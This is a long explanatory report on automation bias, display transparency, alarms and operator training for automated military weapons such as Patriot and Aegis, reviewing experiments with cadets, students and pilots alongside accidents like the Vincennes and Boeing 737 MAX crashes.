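An automated aid's reliability can also make its errors harder to catch. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that people may neglect good advice from an unreliable aid and accept bad advice from a reliable one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera likewise reported more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

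Higher stakes seem to make people more careful. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which some decisions put more of the participants' money at risk. Participants could check the automated aid's advice with a calculator, but were penalized for using it. When more money was at risk, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload and, with the less transparent aid, took longer to decide. An operator with only a few seconds may want to be just as careful but lack the time.

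### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Salatino and colleagues tested how time pressure affected 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone pilots and decided whether to attack. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others, either because there were no enemies or because the danger to civilians and infrastructure was too great. The rest were dilemmas in which attacking might harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back might harm allied troops.

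Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They worked with and without an AI, which gave its recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. They attacked in 96% of the justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the dilemmas. The paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI on these decisions.

Participants may still have followed the AI, because the researchers analysed how often people attacked, not how often they agreed with the recommendation. If the AI had advised attacking in half of the dilemmas, a person who always obeyed it would have attacked about as often as one who tossed a coin. The sample was also small, and judging by the reported statistics, the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 of the 36 participants.

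After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a 4-second limit. In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences were statistically significant but small, and participants still felt largely responsible.

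Salatino and colleagues think the effect of time pressure supports the idea that rushed people may rely too much on automation. The ratings can't establish that, because people might feel less responsible for any decision they had only 4 seconds to make, even without a machine.

Others fear that a weaker sense of responsibility leads to worse decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to share the blame if things go wrong. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre raises a similar concern that soldiers who can blame their equipment will take less care to prevent mistakes. Participants in the Brussels study felt slightly less responsible with AI, but the paper reports no matching change in how often they attacked.

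### Are cadets different from the public?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

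In most rounds an adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch to it. The researchers presented the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

Participants switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 4.1 points when it was a human. Difficulty therefore made people rely more on advice in general, with no sign of a greater effect for AI advice. The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. The time limit also seems to have applied to the first identification, before participants saw any advice.

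The estimated chance of switching after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

A follow-up by the two researchers, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), suggests that military personnel do this task differently from members of the public. The two had earlier argued that members of the public were suitable participants because there was no reason to expect such a difference. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended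 university.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are shares of all such rounds, including the ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

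The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public and about 50% for guessing. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers think West Point's training may have helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

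The cadets switched about as often after advice from the AI (6.5% of rounds) as after advice from a human (6.1%), and the difference could easily be chance. Testing mattered more, as they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. Their mistakes therefore look more like ordinary trust in advice than a bias towards machines.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. Much of this apparent aversion probably comes from how they counted. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so roughly 519 of the easier rounds would have had it. The published total for algorithm aversion is 516, which seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft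 correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

The Vincennes has been cited as a real case of algorithm aversion because the crew's judgement overrode correct information from Aegis. The label fits loosely at best, since Captain Rogers's air warfare adviser passed on the false altitude without looking at his console and so could hardly have rejected its reading.

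### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

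The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on one study. The experiment compared sources of information, not hurried and unhurried decisions. It also measured relative trust, so it would show no bias towards AI even if soldiers approved too many strikes whoever recommended them. Approving fewer strikes on an AI's information is a mistake only if the information is good and the strike is justified.

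The study was also a simulation. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so nobody would die because of an answer. Accounts of real operations are less reassuring, though researchers dispute them. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. According to the reports cited there, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

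Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders order their staff to accept any target above a certain score, an operator who quickly approves a target is obeying that order, and teaching operators about automation bias would do little to prevent mistakes.

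The study by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a simpler decision, whether to shoot a person on a screen. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some clips had a label like those image recognition software produces, and half of these labels were wrong.

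In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear video, and the labels had no significant effect. Cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for a second group of 27. These cadets were right 69.4% of the time with correct labels, 66.7% with none and 72.2% with wrong ones. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped most, so chance probably explains much of the variation. With only 27 people, the second round could also have missed a fairly large effect.

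The object the stranger carried mattered far more. For the clear video, with a wrong label and a stranger in military clothing, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if the stranger had a rifle and 32% if the stranger had an oddly shaped camera. By that estimate, most cadets would have shot the person with the camera. The researchers' model used a single effect of labels for both objects, so it can't show whether a correct label would have saved that person.

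Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Some found the clips slow and felt no urgency. The researchers suggest that cadets might rely more on labels if they had less time to look for themselves.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how reliable the machine was. In the aircraft experiments and the Australian one, the advice was wrong about half the time. When there are only two possible answers, such advice is no better than guessing, so ignoring it is the best policy. A cadet who ignored it would seem independent, but might behave differently with a system that had been right for months.

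A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator identifies 77% of aircraft correctly, as the cadets did in practice, and an aid identifies 95% correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that the aid is right when the two disagree is

(0.95 × 0.23) / (0.95 × 0.23 + 0.05 × 0.77) ≈ 85%

With an aid that is right half the time, the figure drops to 23%. So when the operator and the aid disagree, the operator should usually follow the good aid but not the bad one.

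Now suppose that time pressure reduces the operator's own accuracy to 60%. When the operator and the good aid disagree, the chance that the aid is right rises to

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 93%

A rushed operator then has good reason to follow the machine more, which isn't necessarily automation bias. But an operator who always defers to the aid will also accept all its errors, such as classifying a friendly jet as a missile.

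The calculation applies only if the operator has some independent evidence. The cadets could see the wings of an aircraft or the object in a stranger's hand. A Patriot operator sees a symbol the computer has drawn, so more time would help only if the operator could use it to check a second source.

The stakes also differed in kind. An officer who turns down a planned strike can often ask for more intelligence and reconsider, but an air defence operator who rejects a correct warning may be dead within a minute. Shereshevsky argues that people hesitate to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which fits the Israeli results. In air defence, fear of an incoming missile could instead make the operator more likely to rely on the machine.

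Time limits in seconds are hard to compare across tasks. Twenty seconds felt slow to some of the Australian cadets, who only had to watch one person, while 12 seconds was short for choosing between several vehicles. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces in the war against Iran used Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Even minutes can be too few if checking the evidence behind each target takes longer.

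Many of the military participants were cadets, and the West Point and Australian groups were volunteers, so they were not a representative sample of weapon crews either. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their test with sergeants, older officers and other military branches. None of these studies followed a crew that had worked with the same weapon for months, as Patriot crews do.

### When doing nothing lets the weapon fire

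Most of these experiments tested advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it. In the aircraft test, participants who didn't switch kept their own answer. In Brussels, the next trial began if a participant ran out of time. A weapon in automatic mode, however, acts unless a person stops it.

In another invented example, rushed operators again face 100 recommendations to fire, 10 of them wrong. They approve 3 of the wrong ones, reject 5 and run out of time on 2. Of the 90 correct ones, they approve 70, reject 2 and run out of time on 18.

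| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at wrong targets | 3 | 5 |
| Real threats not fired at | 20 | 2 |

The operators trust the computer equally in both modes. Only the effect of their indecision differs, so in automatic mode a crew that deeply distrusts its weapon can produce the same result as one that defers to it, if its doubts come too late.

Attitudes to blame might also affect operators differently in the two modes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. An operator who feels this way may be slow to authorise a shot in semi-automatic mode and slow to stop one in automatic mode. Their own experiment couldn't test the second possibility because it counted only errors in which people acted on wrong advice. Experiments in which people must step in after automation fails more closely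 resemble automatic mode, and in those experiments people with more automation took longer to act.

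## Can better displays and alarms help in time?

A better display can help people decide a little faster and accept more of a machine's correct advice. In experiments so far, it has helped them much less to catch the machine's mistakes. An alarm can draw attention to a mistake, but only if the system can detect it, and several alarms at once can hide the cause.

### What the operator needs to see

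To stop a weapon in time, an operator needs to know four things:

- which mode the weapon is in
- what it will do next, and when
- which command would stop it, and how long that command will still work
- how good the weapon's information is.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, covers the first three as observability, predictability and directability. The second, predictability, might have saved the Navy pilot in 2003 if a screen had warned the Patriot director that readying the launchers would start an attack. The fourth mattered on the Gettysburg, where the new watch didn't know that IFF was failing.

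In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a widely used model of transparency, which applies the three levels of situation awareness to what a person knows about the machine. The display lines below are invented examples for an air defence weapon.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goal and current action | Automatic mode. Firing at track 27 in 8 seconds. |
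| 2 | Its reasons | Classified as a missile from its speed and steep descent. No IFF reply, but IFF has failed five times tonight. |
| 3 | What it expects to follow, and how sure it is | If fired: intercept in 25 seconds. If held: track reaches this base in 40 seconds. Classification 87% certain. |

A highly transparent display includes all three levels. In this case they total 47 words, which would take about 12 seconds to read at four words a second, but the weapon fires in 8 seconds. Designers therefore have to replace most of the words with symbols or show the reasons before the countdown starts. The display would also have to show the command that would stop the attack, which the model leaves out.

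### Explaining the machine's advice

A group at the University of Western Australia has tested transparency in a series of experiments, mostly with students. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They compare each vehicle's arrival time, fuel use and risk of discovery, allowing for conditions on the way, such as rain. A computer recommends one vehicle but sometimes gets it wrong, because it has missed one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

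The fuller display shows the computer's scores for each vehicle and the conditions it took into account. If there is rain on a vehicle's route but no rain symbol above its score, the participant has found an error.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with the fuller one. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission, and the computer was wrong a quarter of the time.

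| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

Out of 100 recommendations, students accepted about four more of the 75 correct ones with the fuller display than with the basic one. They accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. If the same happened with a weapon in semi-automatic mode, a crew with the fuller display would fire at more real missiles and at almost as many friendly aircraft.

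*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two later experiments, with 73 and 88 students, that found no significant overall gain from the fuller display in how well participants told good advice from bad. In the second experiment, the display did help people who used it in the last of three blocks, which suggests that they needed practice with the task first.

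The researchers hoped people would read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it, so they let participants choose the display for part of each experiment. Participants chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about a fifth never used it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Participants were no more accurate when they could choose than when they had either display all the time.

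The same paper pools six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, find the work easier and trust the computer more. It did not lead them to reject more wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the computer in general. All six experiments used much the same task. The average for speed leaves out Tatasciore and Loft's time-pressure experiment, in which the researchers varied the time allowed.

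Explanations seem to help least with the most reliable machines. In an experiment with 193 people, Gegoff and colleagues compared a system that was right 65% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. More transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable system, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one. A weapon that has worked well for months is closer to the more reliable system. Its crew has less reason to read explanations, so they may miss the one that contains the error.

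### The time it takes to read

An explanation can also slow people down. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested extra information separately from recommendations. Its 142 students saw either no extra information, the computer's final scores, or the scores and how the computer reached them. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

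Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without extra information and 17.8 seconds with it. But students who saw the working took 15.7 seconds, while those who saw only the scores took 19.9. The researchers attribute this difference to the simple symbols in the fullest display. People who see only a final score may also be slower because they have to redo the sum to check it.

The students with extra information also had to report after each mission whether it was accurate, so they may have read it more carefully than an operator in a hurry would.

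In the earlier invented example, the median response time was 12 seconds and 85% of operators met a 20-second deadline. A display that added 3.6 seconds to the median would lower that share to 69%. One that cut the median by a second, as the fuller display did in 2024, would raise the share to 88%.

Some researchers would rather give people the information without a recommendation, so that they have to think for themselves. The experiment gave this idea a little support. Without a recommendation, students correctly judged whether the information was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 93% when they had one. But they chose the right vehicle only 85% of the time without a recommendation, compared with 89% with one. The extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

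### Should the machine state its confidence?

In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, which makes this a favourable test of them, but they had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

Students did use the labels. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the computer was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. In each 100 missions, 20 of the wrong recommendations had the lower label and five had the higher one. The number of wrong recommendations that students accepted was therefore about

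20 × 0.26 + 5 × 0.36 = 7.0

Students without the labels accepted about 6.9. The labels moved people's suspicion from one group of recommendations to the other without reducing the number of mistakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe earlier studies with mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an up-to-date measure of how confident an automated aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only how reliable the aid was overall, but many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing how certain an aid was when people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots.

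For weapons, Puscas doubts that a figure such as "87% probability" of a legitimate target would help much, since the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough. That depends on what each mistake would cost. If shooting down a friendly jet is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the operator should fire only when the chance of a missile is above

10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

and so should hold fire at 87%. If letting the missile through is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the operator should fire. Nobody can settle this in a few seconds at a console. A percentage is useful only if someone has chosen the threshold beforehand and the machine's percentages are accurate, which is hard to establish for rare errors in combat.

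### Licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator

Students learning a new task may use a display differently from professionals. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three studies with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two made the plant's small automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, more visible, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation took over carrying out operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did not find the same benefits there, and they caution against assuming that transparency helps with automation that takes over a person's work.

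By analogy, it should be fairly easy to help a weapon crew by showing whether a launcher is on standby, and harder to help them follow an automatic engagement while it runs. The third study changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so either change could explain the result. Still, these crews were much closer to trained weapon operators than students are, and transparency failed in the case that most resembles automatic mode.

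### False alarms

With an alarm, the operator doesn't have to watch constantly for a problem. But if the problem is rare, most of the alerts will be false, even if the alarm is accurate.

Suppose that a second computer checks every engagement and sounds an alarm if the target may be friendly. One engagement in 100 is wrong. The alarm sounds for 95% of the wrong engagements and 5% of the correct ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

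(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

An operator who held fire at every alarm would stop about five correct engagements for each wrong one. The crew of a ship under missile attack might soon learn to ignore the alarm.

The designer could make the alarm less sensitive. If it sounded for 1% of correct engagements and 70% of wrong ones, about 41% of alarms would be genuine. But it would miss 30% of wrong engagements, and a crew that relied on it might not look for those.

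Researchers have tested a graded alarm with three levels ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") instead of two. Wiczorek and Manzey found benefits from such alarms, presumably because people could better estimate how likely a real problem was. A weapon could use one signal for "check this track" and another for "hold fire now". The first signal would help only if the crew had time to check.

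### Several alerts at once

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software that relied on this one sensor then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a movement almost at once. US guidelines allowed about four seconds for this. According to a congressional investigation published in 2020, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

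In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the fault's other effects. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while the aircraft kept pitching down.

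A crew could still recover. The day before the first crash, other pilots had the same trouble in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that was moving the tail surface. An extra pilot in the cockpit could think about the problem without having to fly.

The board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration have Boeing reassess its assumptions about pilots' responses, accounting for every alert a fault could set off. It also wanted human factors experts to help develop better methods for testing such assumptions, and it called for design standards for tools that would help pilots see which failure mattered most.

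The same gap could arise in tests of a weapon. If testers simulate only an unwanted launch, the crew may stop it quickly because nothing else is wrong. A real radar fault could also produce false tracks, a lost data link and warnings from neighbouring units. To learn how long the crew needs, testers should introduce the fault itself and let all its effects appear.

### What official guidance requires

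The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version had almost the same three requirements. In 2023 the Pentagon added an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly indicates which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

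The 2023 directive also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. In its annotated copy of the directive, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) links this addition to the spread of deep learning, a form of machine learning whose results are often hard to explain.

None of the three interface requirements includes a time limit. A display that a trained operator can understand in a minute could be useless to one who has five seconds. The directive also requires realistic testing, which could reveal this problem if testers time the crew. Its broader standard, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", gives designers little help. As Tan points out, that phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

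Puscas warns against treating "readily understandable" as a call for simplicity. Several of the experts interviewed for the UNIDIR study thought that a simple screen often hides a system's complexity without reducing it. The study reports other proposals that an interface should show the current mode and the limits within which the automation works, help the operator through a change of mode, and indicate when the system needs human input. It also describes ideas for keeping a bored operator alert, such as search tasks and messages that prompt a status check. One expert said that a sudden event after a long quiet spell is hard to make sense of "no matter how good the interface is".

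The study also distinguishes transparency, which helps people follow a system's actions as they happen, from explanations given afterwards. An explanation can help a crew review an engagement and understand the weapon better next time, but reading one in combat may only add to their workload. An explanation that seems complete may also lead others to put all the blame for an error on the operator who failed to spot it.

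These concerns are reasonable, but the study is based on interviews and earlier research, much of it on cars, and did not test a weapon display. It calls for much more research on what information operators need in different kinds of operation.

### Faults that the display cannot show

A system can't report a fault it hasn't detected. The launcher that shot down the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020 was misaligned, so even an excellent display of the reasons for the computer's output would have been based on the wrong bearing, and it might have made the crew more confident.

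The Australian students were better placed to catch the computer's errors because the map, which was always right, was on the same screen. For weapon operators to check the computer this way, their display would also have to show a second source, such as flight plans or another unit's radar track.

An independent and correct source helps only if someone looks at it. Puscas attributes the belief that the Iranian airliner was descending towards the Vincennes to a poorly designed display. The display may be part of the reason, but the air warfare adviser also never checked his own console. Admiral Fogarty suggested showing altitude on the large shared screens, where several officers could have noticed the error without searching for it.

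A display can also give clues to faults that the software doesn't recognise. It could show how long the computer has been running, when the crew last checked the launcher's alignment, and how often IFF has failed during the past day. This needs only a clock and a log. At Dhahran in 1991, a displayed running time of 100 hours would have been a clue that the Patriot battery needed a restart, but only if the crew knew that 100 hours was too long.

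## Can training prepare operators for behaviour they have never seen?

Training can prepare people for a new version of a problem they have practised, especially if they had to work out what was wrong each time. In one simulator experiment, nine of ten airline pilots who had practised this way landed safely after a combination of failures that was new to them, compared with two of the ten who had practised the same failures as predictable drills. There is much less evidence for weapon crews. Training has also done little so far to make people notice a failure sooner.

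### What the Army found after 2003

Along with his remark about a day of boredom and a minute of panic, General Vane asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" To answer him, Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents on the two Patriot shootdowns, interviewing people and watching crews train and work. Hawley described the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

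The team concluded that Patriot crews had trusted the automation uncritically and had in effect handed control to it. But the team was careful not to blame the crews too much. Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch. The Army had then given the operators short courses built on rote drills, in which crews repeat a set procedure until they can carry it out reliably. The Army considered crews ready for duty once they had got through the drills. Its own board of inquiry also criticised the drills, and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training.

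Hawley calls crews who learn this way "brittle", a word he also uses for Patriot's algorithms. A crew that is brittle in the same way adds little, since operators are there to handle the situations the computer can't.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. It also moved people between jobs too quickly. According to research Hawley cites, an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become solidly competent. Some of the turnover came from fighting two wars at once, but a considerable amount came from ordinary personnel administration.

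### What the Army changed

The Army came to accept that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps its most important change. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses and taught operators to question the computer's classification of a track. A new feature called Weapon Safe replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby. When it is on, Patriot fires only if an operator explicitly consents. Design changes like this one gave crews new procedures to learn and so increased the need for training, which mildly surprised Hawley's team.

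The laboratory also worked with the Army's Air Defense School to show what better training might look like. Expert soldiers taught members of a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice, in which trainees work through difficult cases chosen to stretch them. Hawley reports good results but gives no scores. Afterwards, units could buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change the teaching methods, which Hawley's team thought mattered most.

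By 2011 the Pentagon's director of testing, Michael Gilmore, had concluded that Patriot needed operators with more expertise than the Army's training standard produced. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer and that operators still moved on before they became proficient. Adding the 2003 accidents to the course helps crews recognise a repeat of them, but the next failure may look different. That may be why crews still struggled in tests that departed from the script.

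### Patriot and Aegis

Armies and navies can train people very differently to use similar machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, and at their most automated settings both fire unless a person stops them.

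| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default | The Navy preferred people to make the decisions, with several sailors helping to identify a track |
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged crews to react fast and trust the system | A 1991 manual warned that equipment could fail and gave the crew responsibility |
| Accidents discussed | In 2003, crews accepted the computer's wrong classifications | In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes did not act on the computer's correct data |

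Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that people who have learned to be sceptical of a machine can still misread it, especially under extreme stress. They do not conclude that the Navy's approach is safe.

Their report came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18, an accident that complicates the contrast. People on the Gettysburg made the decision to fire, as is preferred in Navy doctrine, but investigators partly blamed the crew for trusting the ship's technology too much, a problem Hawley had also found in Patriot crews. The cruiser had also trained very little with its carrier. Leaving the decision to people evidently doesn't ensure that they question the information they base it on.

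The 1991 manual has a similar problem. It warns that IFF may not be working properly and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. But if time is short, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A hurried crew that followed this rule would fire because a contact didn't reply, even if the crew knew the equipment was unreliable. The manual was more than 30 years old by 2024, so it may not have influenced the Gettysburg's crew.

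The comparison can't show how much of the difference between the two services comes from training. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles, which usually leave less time to decide than aircraft do. There were also too few accidents to show which approach fails more often.

### Practising under stress

The attack on the Stark and the shootdown by the Vincennes led the Office of Naval Research to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, as McCarthy, Johnston and Paris recount in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*. One method from this period was stress exposure training.

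Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, explain the reasoning behind it. Instructors usually teach in calm, predictable conditions because people learn a new skill most easily that way. For some tasks, however, calm practice does little for performance under stress. Stress exposure training therefore has three stages:

1. Trainees learn what kinds of stress to expect and how these may affect their feelings and their work.
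2. They learn skills that help under stress, such as dividing their attention between several tasks.
3. They practise those skills while the instructor gradually adds pressure, such as noise, a heavier workload or less time.

Stress in training has to increase gradually because research suggests that such training works only if trainees succeed at it. A crew that fails every exercise may learn to expect failure.

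TADMUS tested several kinds of training, mostly with teams of three or five. It also tested a decision-support display with pairs of officers acting as captain and tactical action officer. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that both the training and the display improved performance under stress.

In 1999 the researchers were planning a final experiment to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. Each team would defend a ship in four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The team members were experienced naval officers, and their roles included tactical information coordinator and identification supervisor. On the Vincennes, the crew members in those two roles had passed on the false reports.

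The training took about five and a half hours. Officers first took computer lessons on decision making and a short workshop on teamwork. They then fought a practice scenario together, replayed it to see what had really happened, and discussed where they had communicated well or badly. A team that had reported a climbing aircraft as descending would have seen the mistake in the replay.

The trained teams also had the new display, so either or both could have caused a better score. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but those sessions were mainly for refining the procedure. The study also had only eight teams in each group, so a real improvement of 0.6 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about one time in five, unless the repeated scenarios made the scores unusually consistent.

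More research covers stress inoculation training, which psychologists developed to help people cope with phobias, pain and anger. Stress exposure training is based on this clinical method. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies of 1,837 people.

| Outcome | Correlation with training (r) | The average trained person does better than |
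|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about the particular task | 0.51 | 88% of untrained people |
| General anxiety at the time | 0.37 | 79% of untrained people |
| Performance | 0.30 | 73% of untrained people |

The last column converts each correlation, assuming groups of equal size and normally distributed scores. The first step is to express the correlation as a difference in standard deviations, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which is 0.62 for performance.

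The training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance. A weapon crew could therefore finish a course feeling readier than it is, so instructors need to measure its performance as well as its confidence.

Practising the coping skills physically, for example in role play, improved performance much more (r = 0.48) than imagining them did (r = 0.16). Smaller groups also did better, but extra sessions did not measurably improve performance. These findings come from about a dozen tests of performance, only one of them outside a laboratory.

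A later meta-analysis, *Pressure training for performance domains* by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, found a similar benefit for people who practised physical or technical skills under simulated pressure, in sport and in fields such as law enforcement. With one outlier removed, the average improvement was 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.12). Both beginners and experienced people could benefit. The researchers still wanted tests of how long the improvement lasts and whether it appears in real situations.

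Stress training may keep an operator thinking clearly, but it doesn't by itself teach them to recognise a failure they have never met.

### Familiar drills and unfamiliar failures

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) also shows how little a well-rehearsed drill can prove. In it, Casner and colleagues describe their experiment putting 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator, some of them by surprise. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their regular training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

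Richard Geven, an airline pilot who helped run the study, said that ordinary drills leave out recognising an emergency in its many forms. Pilots who know what is coming, and when, practise only the response. But the unfamiliar versions were also more surprising, so the study can't separate the effect of poor recognition from that of surprise.

In 2018 Dutch researchers tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of the pilots seldom flew. Each pilot made 14 practice flights and had to deal with a failed engine or a faulty rudder on every one.

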